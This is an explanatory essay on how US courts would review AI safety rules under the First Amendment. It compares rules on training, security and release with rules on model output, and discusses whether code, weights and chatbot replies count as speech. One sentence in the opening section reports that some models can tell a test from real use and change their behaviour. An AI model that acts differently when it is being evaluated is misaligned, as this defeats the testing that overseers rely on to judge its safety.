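# Method-based and content-based regulation of frontier AI

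## What method rules and output rules are, and how courts review them

Governments that want to make advanced AI safer can write two broad kinds of rule. Method rules govern how companies build, test, secure and release AI systems, and output rules govern what those systems say and produce. In the United States the choice is constitutional as well as practical, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, and much of what an AI system produces is text, pictures and computer code. A law can't improve safety if a court blocks it, so drafters have good reason to work out early how a judge would review it.

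Most of these rules concern frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models. Statutes often define them by how much computation developers used to train them.

### From training to use

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Further training refines the model for particular tasks and teaches it to refuse some requests. Before release, the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, tests what the model can do, including whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. These tests are imperfect, partly because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

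Developers release models in two main ways. Many sell access as a service, keeping the weights on their own servers and processing customers' requests there, which lets them filter replies, keep logs and close accounts. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. Developers cannot recall these open-weight models, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* singles out their misuse as harder to prevent and trace.

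Developers use several safeguards because any one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes companies combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. A lawmaker could regulate any of these stages, and only some of them involve the model's output.

### Method rules and output rules

Method rules govern how developers build, test, secure, deploy or distribute an AI system, while output rules govern what the system may, must or must not produce.

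A legislature could address the same risk with a method rule or an output rule. To keep a model from helping someone make a chemical weapon, it could order developers to secure the weights against theft, which is a method rule, or order that no model explain how to make a nerve agent, which is an output rule. To reduce cyberattacks, it could require developers to measure a model's hacking ability before release, or forbid models to write working attack code. To reduce fraud, it could make developers check the identity of customers who buy access in bulk, or require every chatbot to tell people that it is a machine. As the chatbot requirement shows, an output rule can compel speech as well as prohibit it.

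Both kinds of rule have practical drawbacks, even if no one challenges them in court. An output rule specifies the harm directly, and an inspector can often spot a violation by reading the model's reply. But it doesn't address the theft of a model's weights, which would let the thief run the model elsewhere. A method rule can require precautions against theft, but the legislature has to guess which precautions work.

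The most demanding method rules would require developers to get permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses a scheme of "approval regulation" in which a government agency would decide whether a developer could train a model, release its weights or offer access to it over the internet. The scheme is based on the US systems for certifying aircraft, approving drugs and licensing nuclear reactors.

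Disclosure duties are harder to classify as method rules or output rules. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. It counts as a method rule here because it concerns developers' methods, but it works by compelling companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that compelling a company to publish information about its products regulates its speech, so such laws face First Amendment review.

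"Method-based" is a drafter's term, not a legal category in American courts. Courts ask whether a law regulates speech or conduct, whether the First Amendment protects that speech, whether the speech is commercial, and whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message, or if it is justified by that message. Other laws that burden speech are content-neutral. The nearest thing to a method rule in recent case law is probably a rule on the design of social media sites. Calling a law a design rule does not make it content-neutral. *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), a survey by Congress's research agency, the Congressional Research Service, finds that design laws may get easier review if they are content-neutral.

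The two distinctions overlap without matching, as four simple rules show.

| | Likely to survive in a US court | Likely to fall in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| **Method rule** | Secure the weights against theft | Train the model to hold approved political views |
| **Output rule** | Produce no sexual abuse images of real children | Produce no criticism of the president |

A duty to train a model to hold approved views regulates training, but its purpose is to control what the model says. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, describes a similar real proposal, draft Chinese rules from April 2023 that would have required companies to reflect "socialist core values". An American version would be viewpoint-based, meaning that it would favour one opinion on a subject over another, and courts almost always strike such laws down. Sunstein's own example of a viewpoint-based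 rule is a ban on criticising the president. On this account, either rule can fail even if AI has no rights of its own, because the people who use it and read its replies have rights.

The ban on abuse images, by contrast, concerns only output, and it can stand because the First Amendment does not protect that material. Sunstein argues that unprotected speech stays unprotected when a machine produces it, which would also cover fraud, criminal solicitation and (within constitutional limits) libel. The word "real" in the table matters because the Supreme Court protected "virtual" images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), though Sunstein suggests that current technology may be a reason to revisit that ruling.

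### The levels of review in US courts

A law can burden protected speech and still be constitutional. Once a court decides that the First Amendment applies, it usually chooses a level of scrutiny, which sets how important the government's aim must be and how closely the law must fit that aim. Lawyers call this fit "tailoring".

Rational-basis review is the minimum that all legislation must meet. A law passes if a court can conceive of any facts that would give it a reasonable basis, so nearly every law does. The U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) that this test applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech. Courts sometimes also apply it to laws about conduct that happen to affect a speaker. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let the authorities enforce a general public-health law against premises that housed a bookshop, and held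 that the First Amendment did not apply. Anyone defending a duty to secure a data centre would want to cite that case. But the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that when a conduct law incidentally burdens speech, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied something close to rational-basis review and sometimes the tougher intermediate test.

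Zauderer review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the lenient test for commercial disclosures. The required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial. The government must then show that the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception (some courts accept other aims) and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that most disclosure laws survive once a court agrees to apply Zauderer. Getting a court to agree is now the harder step, because judges increasingly dispute what counts as "uncontroversial" and as commercial.

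The Central Hudson test, from 1980, governs restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising and other expression that concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. If the speech is lawful and not misleading, the government must prove that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances it, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary, though a reasonable fit is enough to meet this last requirement. Laws do survive this test, but less reliably than under Zauderer.

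Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which resembles the Central Hudson test, to content-neutral laws. The government must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It does not have to choose the least restrictive method. Courts uphold a fair share of laws under this test. A limit on the volume of concerts in a park can pass, for example, and in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on destroying draft cards, even though some people burned theirs in protest.

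Governments rarely win under strict scrutiny, the usual test for content-based laws outside the commercial field. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. By its own count in *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court has only once found that a speech law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it. In that case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations and deferred to the executive branch's reading of the facts on national security. Many drafters of AI rules would also plead national security, but *Holder* is only one case. Judges sometimes strike down viewpoint-based laws without applying the test.

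Under both the intermediate and strict tests, the government must also show evidence of a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) collects cases in which the government had a weighty interest in the abstract but lost because it could not show that the harm was real. For laws that restrict speech as a precaution, the Supreme Court has required proof that the problem is serious and that the measure will materially help. Such proof is hard to provide for AI safety laws because the gravest harms that legislators fear have not happened yet. A method rule that a court treats as ordinary regulation of conduct largely avoids this difficulty, because rational-basis review does not require such proof.

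The litigation over the Texas law in *Paxton* shows most clearly how much the choice of test can affect the outcome. The law requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The court of appeals applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the age checks by six votes to three. The majority accepted that filters might work as well or better, but held that Texas did not have to choose them under that test. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court had applied strict scrutiny and kept a federal law on hold because filters might work as well or better.

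### Prior restraint

The doctrine of prior restraint concerns when a restriction applies, whereas the tests described so far concern how good the government's reasons are. A prior restraint is a ban or licence requirement that applies before publication. An ordinary penalty comes afterwards, once the speaker has had a chance to put up a defence. American courts apply a "heavy presumption" against the validity of prior restraints because they resemble the press licensing of 16th- and 17th-century England, under which the government decided what printers could print.

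The presumption is not absolute. States license many businesses for health and safety reasons unrelated to censorship. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that previewed films, set out procedural safeguards for schemes that screen content. One safeguard is that the government must go to court promptly to justify a refusal. A content-neutral permit system needs only adequate standards to guide the official and effective review by a judge.

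Mark and Scher apply this division to AI. They expect courts to treat government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, lawful only against a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They think a requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model would be an administrative prior restraint, and that courts would probably uphold it. Their forecast relies on older cases about older technology, but it explains why a licensing bill needs deadlines, written criteria and judicial review.

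### Facial challenges and preliminary injunctions

The type of constitutional challenge a company brings also affects whom a ruling protects. In an as-applied challenge, the company argues that a provision is unconstitutional in the company's own circumstances, and a win usually helps only that company. In a facial challenge, it argues that the provision is unconstitutional in all or most of its applications, and a win stops the government from enforcing the provision against anyone.

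Facial challenges are hard to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent back two cases over Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts, because the lower courts had considered too few of the laws' applications. A challenger must show that a law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision to mean that a judge may have to identify everything the law covers, choose and apply a test for each application that affects protected speech, and then compare the results.

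This should help a broad method statute. If a law makes developers secure their servers, report accidents and test their models, many of its applications may involve no speech at all, and a company that challenges the whole law has to account for them. A flat ban on a kind of output benefits less, because it may raise the same First Amendment problem every time it applies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned this way in 2024 about one requirement in a state online privacy law.

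Most court rulings on AI laws so far are preliminary. A preliminary injunction is an order that blocks a law while the case proceeds. The judge estimates whether the challenger is likely to win and weighs the harm of waiting. This is often done with limited evidence, and the estimate can change. When the Supreme Court left the injunction in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* in place, it stressed that the factual record was more than five years old and made clear that it was not ruling definitively on the law.

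The challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, calls for the same caution. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied Elon Musk's company xAI a preliminary injunction, so the law stayed in force. Yet, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report, the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The ruling therefore does not prove that AI disclosure laws are constitutional.

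EU courts review limits on rights for proportionality rather than sorting rules by content in this way. A limit must be suitable and necessary for a legitimate aim, and not excessive in relation to it.

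## Checking whether code, weights and outputs count as speech

A drafter first checks whether the rule affects protected speech, because a rule that doesn't is subject only to rational-basis review. Courts look at the particular thing a law regulates, so the answer may differ for an AI system's source code, its weights, its developer's training choices and the text it produces.

Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if a court has to test a restriction on it, and protects the activity if the restriction fails the test. Some people who published code have persuaded courts that the First Amendment covers it but still lost their cases.

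### Source code

Programmers write source code in languages that other people can read, such as Python. Software then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Much of the law on code as speech comes from three appeals decided between 1999 and 2001.

The first case began when Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He wanted to share the source code and a paper describing it, but encryption export rules required the State Department's permission, which it refused for both. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the trial judge ruled for Bernstein and called object code a protected language too.

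In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed on narrower grounds. It held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, because they write it to state ideas precisely and to let colleagues check them. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint. The government had argued that it cared only about what the software could do, and the majority answered that people read source code as well as run it. The majority expressed no view on object code. One judge in the majority added that the code's function of controlling a computer is not protected, and the dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool".

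*Bernstein* no longer has legal force, though judges have continued to cite it. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein says the State Department settled and let Bernstein post the code. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) says the government made the dispute moot by changing its encryption rules.

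The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the same export rules. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Because code also has a practical function, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

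*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of the three for a drafter. The defendant had posted source and object code for a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and a federal copyright statute bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit asked whom a programmer addresses through code:

- If the programmer is addressing a computer, the First Amendment never protects the instruction.
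- If the programmer is addressing an ordinary user, protection depends on whether the code conveys something to that person's mind. A click that sets the program running is not enough.
- If the programmer is addressing another programmer, the code is speech. The court included object code, because some programmers can understand it.

Corley's posting was speech of the last kind, but the court still upheld the statute and ruled against Corley. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the statute covered the program for its ability to decrypt a disc, regardless of what the program might teach a reader. Atkinson and colleagues note that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the same approach in 2022, in another challenge to the same statute.

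A recent case about 3D-printed guns has made it harder to establish that code counts as speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, after it had settled an earlier dispute. The state legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued.

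The plaintiffs in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* lost in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region that includes New Jersey, on February 12, 2026. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts must not assume it does. Whoever claims coverage has to show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. Judges should look at the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it conveys.

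Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task without communicating anything to anyone. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank is an effective way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but that doesn't make the robbery speech. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional, which will be useful to anyone drafting a rule on AI and hacking.

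The court left open whether gun files are speech because the complaint didn't explain what the files contained or how people used them. It only listed file formats and asserted that every file had artistic and political value. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add the missing facts, and they declined. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, overstates the ruling by summarising it as holding that the First Amendment does not protect pure code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even argues that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protection, if judges find their code expressive enough.

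The Supreme Court may yet take up the question. The plaintiffs filed a petition on August 10, 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). In it, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only with further signs of expressiveness. Edwards reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond by October 26. Only one justice needs to be interested for the Court to request a response, and the request does not mean that the Court will hear the case.

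For now the answer depends partly on where someone sues. Code that AI researchers publish with a paper so that others can check the method is much like Snuffle, and would probably count as speech even in the Third Circuit. Compiled software that serves a chatbot to customers has a much weaker claim there, because its users never see the code or learn anything from it.

### Weights

Weights fit these cases badly. A person writes source code line by line, but no one chooses a model's billions of weights individually.

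Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute model weights. He says people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a small model, but a skilled engineer who looks at its weights learns nothing without running the model or analysing it by computer. Weights don't count as speech just because they are the best way to learn about a model. Rozenshtein quotes Kerr's point that a padlock isn't speech, even though the best way to explain a new one is to hand it over.

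He allows two exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not justify banning a video game on the ground that nobody reads its object code. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation, and a court would then apply intermediate scrutiny.

The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He distinguishes algorithms, which are instructions, from weights, which are data. Courts have long let governments restrict instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs, under intermediate scrutiny. But a language model's weights represent a huge collection of human writing, which is "pure speech", and people choose what goes into the collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer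 differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis reasons that if the writing and the selection are both speech, the resulting model can't deserve less protection than they do. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

Paradis also answers the point about legibility. People cannot read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in an optical fibre, but the First Amendment protects what they carry. Expression does not need a definite meaning either, since courts protect instrumental music, which has none.

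The compact disc shows that Rozenshtein's argument can't depend only on whether people can read the numbers, and *Corley* had already accepted that object code can be speech between programmers. But the comparison helps Paradis less than it seems to, because a disc player reproduces a song that a musician recorded, while a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote, in reply to questions that nobody had asked when training ended. Paradis concedes that models abstract their sources far more than a compressed file does and usually convey no discrete idea, but argues that neither fact matters under existing doctrine. The Third Circuit now asks what code communicates and to whom, so both facts matter in at least that court. Krause also refused to treat all information as speech, and compared code to the aeronautical charts that earlier judges had likened to a compass.

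Paradis's argument has a second gap. Even if choosing the training data is expressive, a rule about the finished weights may not burden that choice. A newspaper's editorial freedom doesn't exempt its printing plant from the fire code. Similarly, a duty to encrypt stored weights and limit which employees can copy them leaves the developer free to train on any data. A ban on publishing the weights is a harder case, because it stops the developer from sharing whatever expression the weights contain.

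Rozenshtein's first exception is also a weak point in his position. He plays it down because most people use models that run on a company's servers and never need the weights. But anyone who wants to run a model privately or modify it has to download them. A laboratory that publishes weights so that other scientists can examine them could also plead the facts about expressive use that Defense Distributed left out. It might still lose to the padlock argument in the Third Circuit, but *Junger* would help it in the Sixth, where the mere possibility of expressive use was enough.

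Rozenshtein seems to have a better argument than Paradis about ordinary commercial distribution. But neither could cite a ruling on weights in 2024, and both were reasoning from cases about other things. They also disagree about whether weights are instructions, as Rozenshtein says, or data, as Paradis says. Atkinson and colleagues agree with Paradis that a model is not made of code, and conclude that it isn't speech at all.

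### Training choices

Developers decide which texts to train on, which answers to reward and which requests the model should refuse. The claim that these decisions are speech relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about social media moderation. Although the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, a majority explained how the First Amendment applies to a curated feed. The majority said that deciding what to include in a compilation of other people's speech, and how to arrange it, is itself expressive activity. The Court had already said the same about newspapers, cable operators and parades.

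*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) extends this to AI developers. Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, compares choosing training data and setting guardrails to editing a newspaper, and xAI has made a similar claim in court about its own training. The best evidence is that the public blamed Google when its image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, and Google changed the system. OpenAI says it applies methods at every stage of training to instil its principles and values in a model.

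Atkinson and colleagues reply that developers influence a model's answers only in general, without knowing how it will answer a given question, and that a model is at most an abstraction of their choices. Companies also sometimes disown the output. Google, for example, tells customers that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. A company that has claimed its model's output as its own speech in one court may have trouble denying responsibility for it in another.

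Neither side can rely on *Moody* completely. Barthold admits that the passage on editing was not strictly necessary to the result, although a majority joined it to guide the lower courts. Paradis notes that the Court did not decide how strictly to review regulation of the algorithms that companies use for moderation. Still, a court that accepts *Moody*'s reasoning would struggle to treat a rule about which opinions a model learns as a rule about engineering. That reasoning applies much less strongly to rules about how many chips a developer uses or how it guards them. Even Barthold, who opposes most AI regulation, accepts that a state can regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use.

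### Outputs

When a chatbot answers a question, the model, its developer or the user might claim a free-speech right in the answer. The user might claim it as the person who asked or as the reader or listener.

The argument that a model itself has free speech rights is the weakest, and Barthold doesn't make it. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court declined to hear a claim that a city had infringed the free speech of Blackie, a cat that its owners exhibited as able to talk.

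A question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* complicates the developer's claim. If a platform has a large language model find and remove "hateful" posts, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice"? She was asking about moderation software, not chatbots, and she didn't answer. Barthold complains that several judges have since treated the question as a holding, including judges in social media cases in the Ninth Circuit and North Carolina.

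In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued Character.ai for negligence and for making a defective product. Her teenage son, who lived in Florida, had taken his own life after becoming attached to the company's chatbot version of a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.ai asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Barrett's concurrence for the idea that speech requires a human choice.

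The *Garcia* ruling has limited weight as precedent. Conway issued it on a motion to dismiss, before the parties had tested the evidence, and it does not bind other courts. The case then settled, so no appeals court will review it. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, doubts the mother's strategy of suing over design, such as missing safeguards for children. That approach resembles the one in *Corley*, where the law targeted what a program did. But the alleged harm in *Garcia* came entirely from what the chatbot told the boy, and Lyons expects courts to treat such a claim as one about the content of speech, even if it is framed as a design claim.

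Barthold thinks a human-choice test would be unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where the paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion in the library's books. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade who excluded a gay group, although they had let in almost everyone else and had no single message. On Barthold's view, one human choice anywhere in the process is enough, provided the end product is expressive. Most software that produces text would meet this very low bar.

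Atkinson and colleagues instead apply a very strict test. They argue that speech needs someone who intends to communicate, and that no one intends the particular words a general-purpose model produces. They build on Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who stress that only humans have the "freedom" in "freedom of speech"; Dan Burk, who compares model output to writing without meaning; and Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who hold that a speaker must know what they are saying when they say it. The practical worry is that if output is speech, governments may be unable to treat AI as a product or make companies pay for the harm it causes.

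They are less consistent about machines. They accept that a future AI with real intentions might produce protected speech, but elsewhere they say that the First Amendment covers only humans and would exclude even a self-aware gorilla. They also concede that a developer who directs a model to deliver a particular message may be speaking through it. This matters for regulation because developers do use safety training to teach models particular messages in some areas, such as what a chatbot should tell someone in distress.

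Users can claim to be the speakers of an output if they adopt it. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a petition and then signs it is plainly speaking. The claim is weaker before they adopt the output because, as Atkinson and colleagues point out, even an elaborate prompt doesn't determine which words the model produces.

Users have their strongest claim as readers, and it doesn't depend on who, if anyone, is speaking. The Supreme Court has often recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it held that a city could not punish a bookseller who didn't know that a book was obscene, because fear of punishment would lead booksellers to stock fewer books and leave the public with less to read. Barthold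 uses *Smith* to argue against the idea that people have a right only to whatever output is left after the government has regulated the developer.

Atkinson and colleagues answer that a listener's right needs a speaker. Someone may find a profound message in the shape of a rock in the park, but the city may still remove the rock. They are right that the precedents do not directly cover this case. Barthold admits that people wrote even the propaganda in *Lamont*, and that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart to someone's right to speak. But the Court has also described access to a wide range of information as valuable apart from any speaker's interest. A chatbot's answer about tax law or the causes of a war is much closer to an encyclopedia entry than to a rock, and a judge may not want to hold that a government could forbid people to read it without a serious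 reason. Sunstein's argument that readers' rights would defeat a ban on criticising the president rests on the same instinct. That view will probably prevail for ordinary text, though no court in these disputes has yet settled the matter.

Models now produce some output that no person reads, such as code and commands that other software carries out at once. Under *Corley*, instructions to a computer are not speech, and under the Third Circuit's test it matters that nobody receives an idea. A rule about what an AI agent may do inside a bank's network is therefore more likely to avoid First Amendment scrutiny than a rule about what a chatbot may explain to a student of network security, even if the model produces the same code in both cases.

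### What a cautious drafter should assume

A drafter should assume that the First Amendment covers anything published for people to read, including source code, and should leave research papers and their accompanying code out of any licensing scheme. If the danger is what a program does when it runs, the law should name that function. *Corley* suggests that such a law can survive a First Amendment challenge even where the code is speech.

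A duty to protect model weights from theft probably doesn't involve speech, but a limit on publishing them might, so the two kinds of rule need separate treatment. For a publication limit, it is safer to plan for at least intermediate scrutiny and to gather evidence of the specific danger before the bill passes. It would also help if researchers and customers could still use the model by other means, because the government could then answer the claim that it had cut them off.

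Training rules are legally safest when they concern security, testing or record-keeping. A rule that names the subjects or opinions a model must learn or avoid is likely to count as a rule about speech, even if its purpose is good. For example, an order to delete everything about nerve agents from the training data selects texts by subject, so its drafter should be ready to defend it as a rule about speech.

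The cautious assumption is that any output meant for a person, whether text, picture or sound, counts as speech, whoever holds the right. *Garcia* is too weak to base a statute on. A rule limited to unprotected speech is legally safer, and Lyons lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as unprotected. If the concern is an AI agent that breaks into computers or moves money, the drafter can prohibit those acts without regulating the model's words.

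## Sorting a draft rule as content-based or content-neutral in US law

If a draft rule may burden protected speech, the drafter next has to work out whether a court will call it content-based. The answer usually decides whether the rule faces strict scrutiny or an easier test. Judges have no official checklist, but five questions cover most of what they would want to know about an AI rule:

1. Does someone have to read the model's output to know whether the rule applies, and does the answer depend on what the output says?
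2. Does the government's reason for the rule depend on the message?
3. Does the rule regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally?
4. Does it single out particular speakers?
5. Can a developer obey it without changing what the model says?

The wording of a draft rule is considered before its purpose because a law that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny, however innocent its purpose.

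### Whether someone must read the output

That principle comes from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, let people leave political signs up for months around an election, but signs directing people to an event could go up only 12 hours beforehand. A small church with no building of its own used such signs to tell people where to find its Sunday service. The Supreme Court struck the rules down because the treatment of each sign depended on its message, and the ruling did not depend on any hostility to the church.

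The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took *Reed* to mean that a law is content-based whenever an inspector has to read a sign to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court said this went too far. Austin let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard owners digitise signs that advertised something elsewhere. An inspector has to read a sign only to find out where the advertised business is, and the sign's subject is irrelevant. The Court therefore treated the distinction as content-neutral.

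A drafter should therefore ask what someone enforcing the law would have to look for. Suppose a law makes developers keep a record of every session in which a model runs code. An auditor has to look at the transcript, but only to see whether any code ran, so the law is probably neutral. If the law covered only sessions about explosives, the auditor would be checking the subject, and the law would be content-based. Under *Reed*, a law can also discriminate more subtly, by defining speech by its function or purpose. After *City of Austin*, such a definition is suspect only when it stands in for a subject or message. If an AI bill uses a word such as "persuasive" or "instructional", the drafter should check whether it does so.

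### Whether the reason depends on the message

A law with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to what the speech says, or if the government adopted it because it disagreed with the message. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the standard example of a content-neutral rule, New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The rule was neutral because the city wanted to control the volume whatever the band was playing, even if the rule affected rock bands more than string quartets.

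The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) partly because of the legislature's own explanations for it. The law barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions if the records would be used for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them to market drugs. Researchers could still have the records. In its formal findings, the legislature objected that drug marketing was one-sided and worked against the state's goals. The Court concluded that Vermont wanted to weaken speech it found too persuasive.

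The findings in an AI bill could create the same problem. A cap on model size looks neutral, and it would stay neutral if legislators justified it in the findings by citing electricity use or the theft of weights. A court would probably treat the same cap as content-based if they wrote that large models are too good at persuading voters.

Legislatures often have several reasons for a law, as Congress did for the one challenged in the Supreme Court case *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The law made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China could collect personal data on 170 million American users through ByteDance, and could secretly alter what those users saw by controlling the recommendation algorithm. TikTok argued that the second fear was about content. The Court did not decide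 which test applies to a law with mixed reasons, because it found that Congress would have passed this one to protect the data alone. It applied intermediate scrutiny because protecting data is unrelated to what anyone says on TikTok and the law's restrictions depended on foreign control.

The Court upheld the law because keeping the data from China was an important aim and a forced sale was suitably tailored to it. TikTok objected that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court called the government's prediction a reasonable inference from substantial evidence and gave its national security judgement substantial respect. The Court also gave Congress some latitude to choose a sale over TikTok's proposed alternatives. This deference should encourage drafters whose main worry is a harm that hasn't happened yet.

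The decision is a weaker precedent than it looks, though. The Court ruled a week after hearing argument, described its own analysis as narrow, and assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, takes the decision to mean that rules on companies' data practices are content-neutral, and says that technology companies have long misread *Sorrell* as a ruling against every privacy law. The decision supports treating rules on data that a foreign adversary could reach as content-neutral, but it is weak support for treating all data rules that way. The choice of test may not have changed the outcome, since the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, had already upheld the same law under strict scrutiny.

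### Whether the rule regulates conduct

Under *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, a law that regulates conduct but also affects expression gets intermediate scrutiny if the government's reason for it is unrelated to the message. Burning a draft card makes the draft harder to run, whatever the protester means by it. A rule requiring developers to secure their servers has a similar justification, because an unsecured server is a risk regardless of what text the model on it produces.

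Colorado argued for a much broader idea of conduct in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), and lost in the Supreme Court. Its law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. Colorado answered that it was regulating a treatment, and the lower courts agreed, applying rational-basis review. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that calling Chiles's words a treatment did not make them conduct, even though the law also covered things that plainly are conduct, such as electric shocks.

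Justice Gorsuch's opinion recognises two situations in which a burden on speech is merely incidental:

- The law restricts speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell contraband is.
- The law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as a ban on outdoor fires does when it stops someone from burning a flag.

Colorado's law fit neither description. The steps clients discussed with Chiles were legal, and the law directly regulated what she said.

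A legislature that calls a chatbot's answers a "service" or a "product feature" should expect the same response. *Chiles* is a limited guide to AI, though. It concerned a human speaker, and Colorado's law took sides by letting counsellors affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. As SCOTUSblog reported, the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, while hinting strongly that the ban would fail. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a content-based law that favoured no viewpoint would be a harder case, because the Court has often been less strict when there is no real risk that officials are censoring ideas. Many AI safety rules would fit that description. A ban on recipes for nerve agents, for example, doesn't favour either side of any debate. But only two justices signed the concurrence, and the majority repeated that content-based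 laws generally get strict scrutiny.

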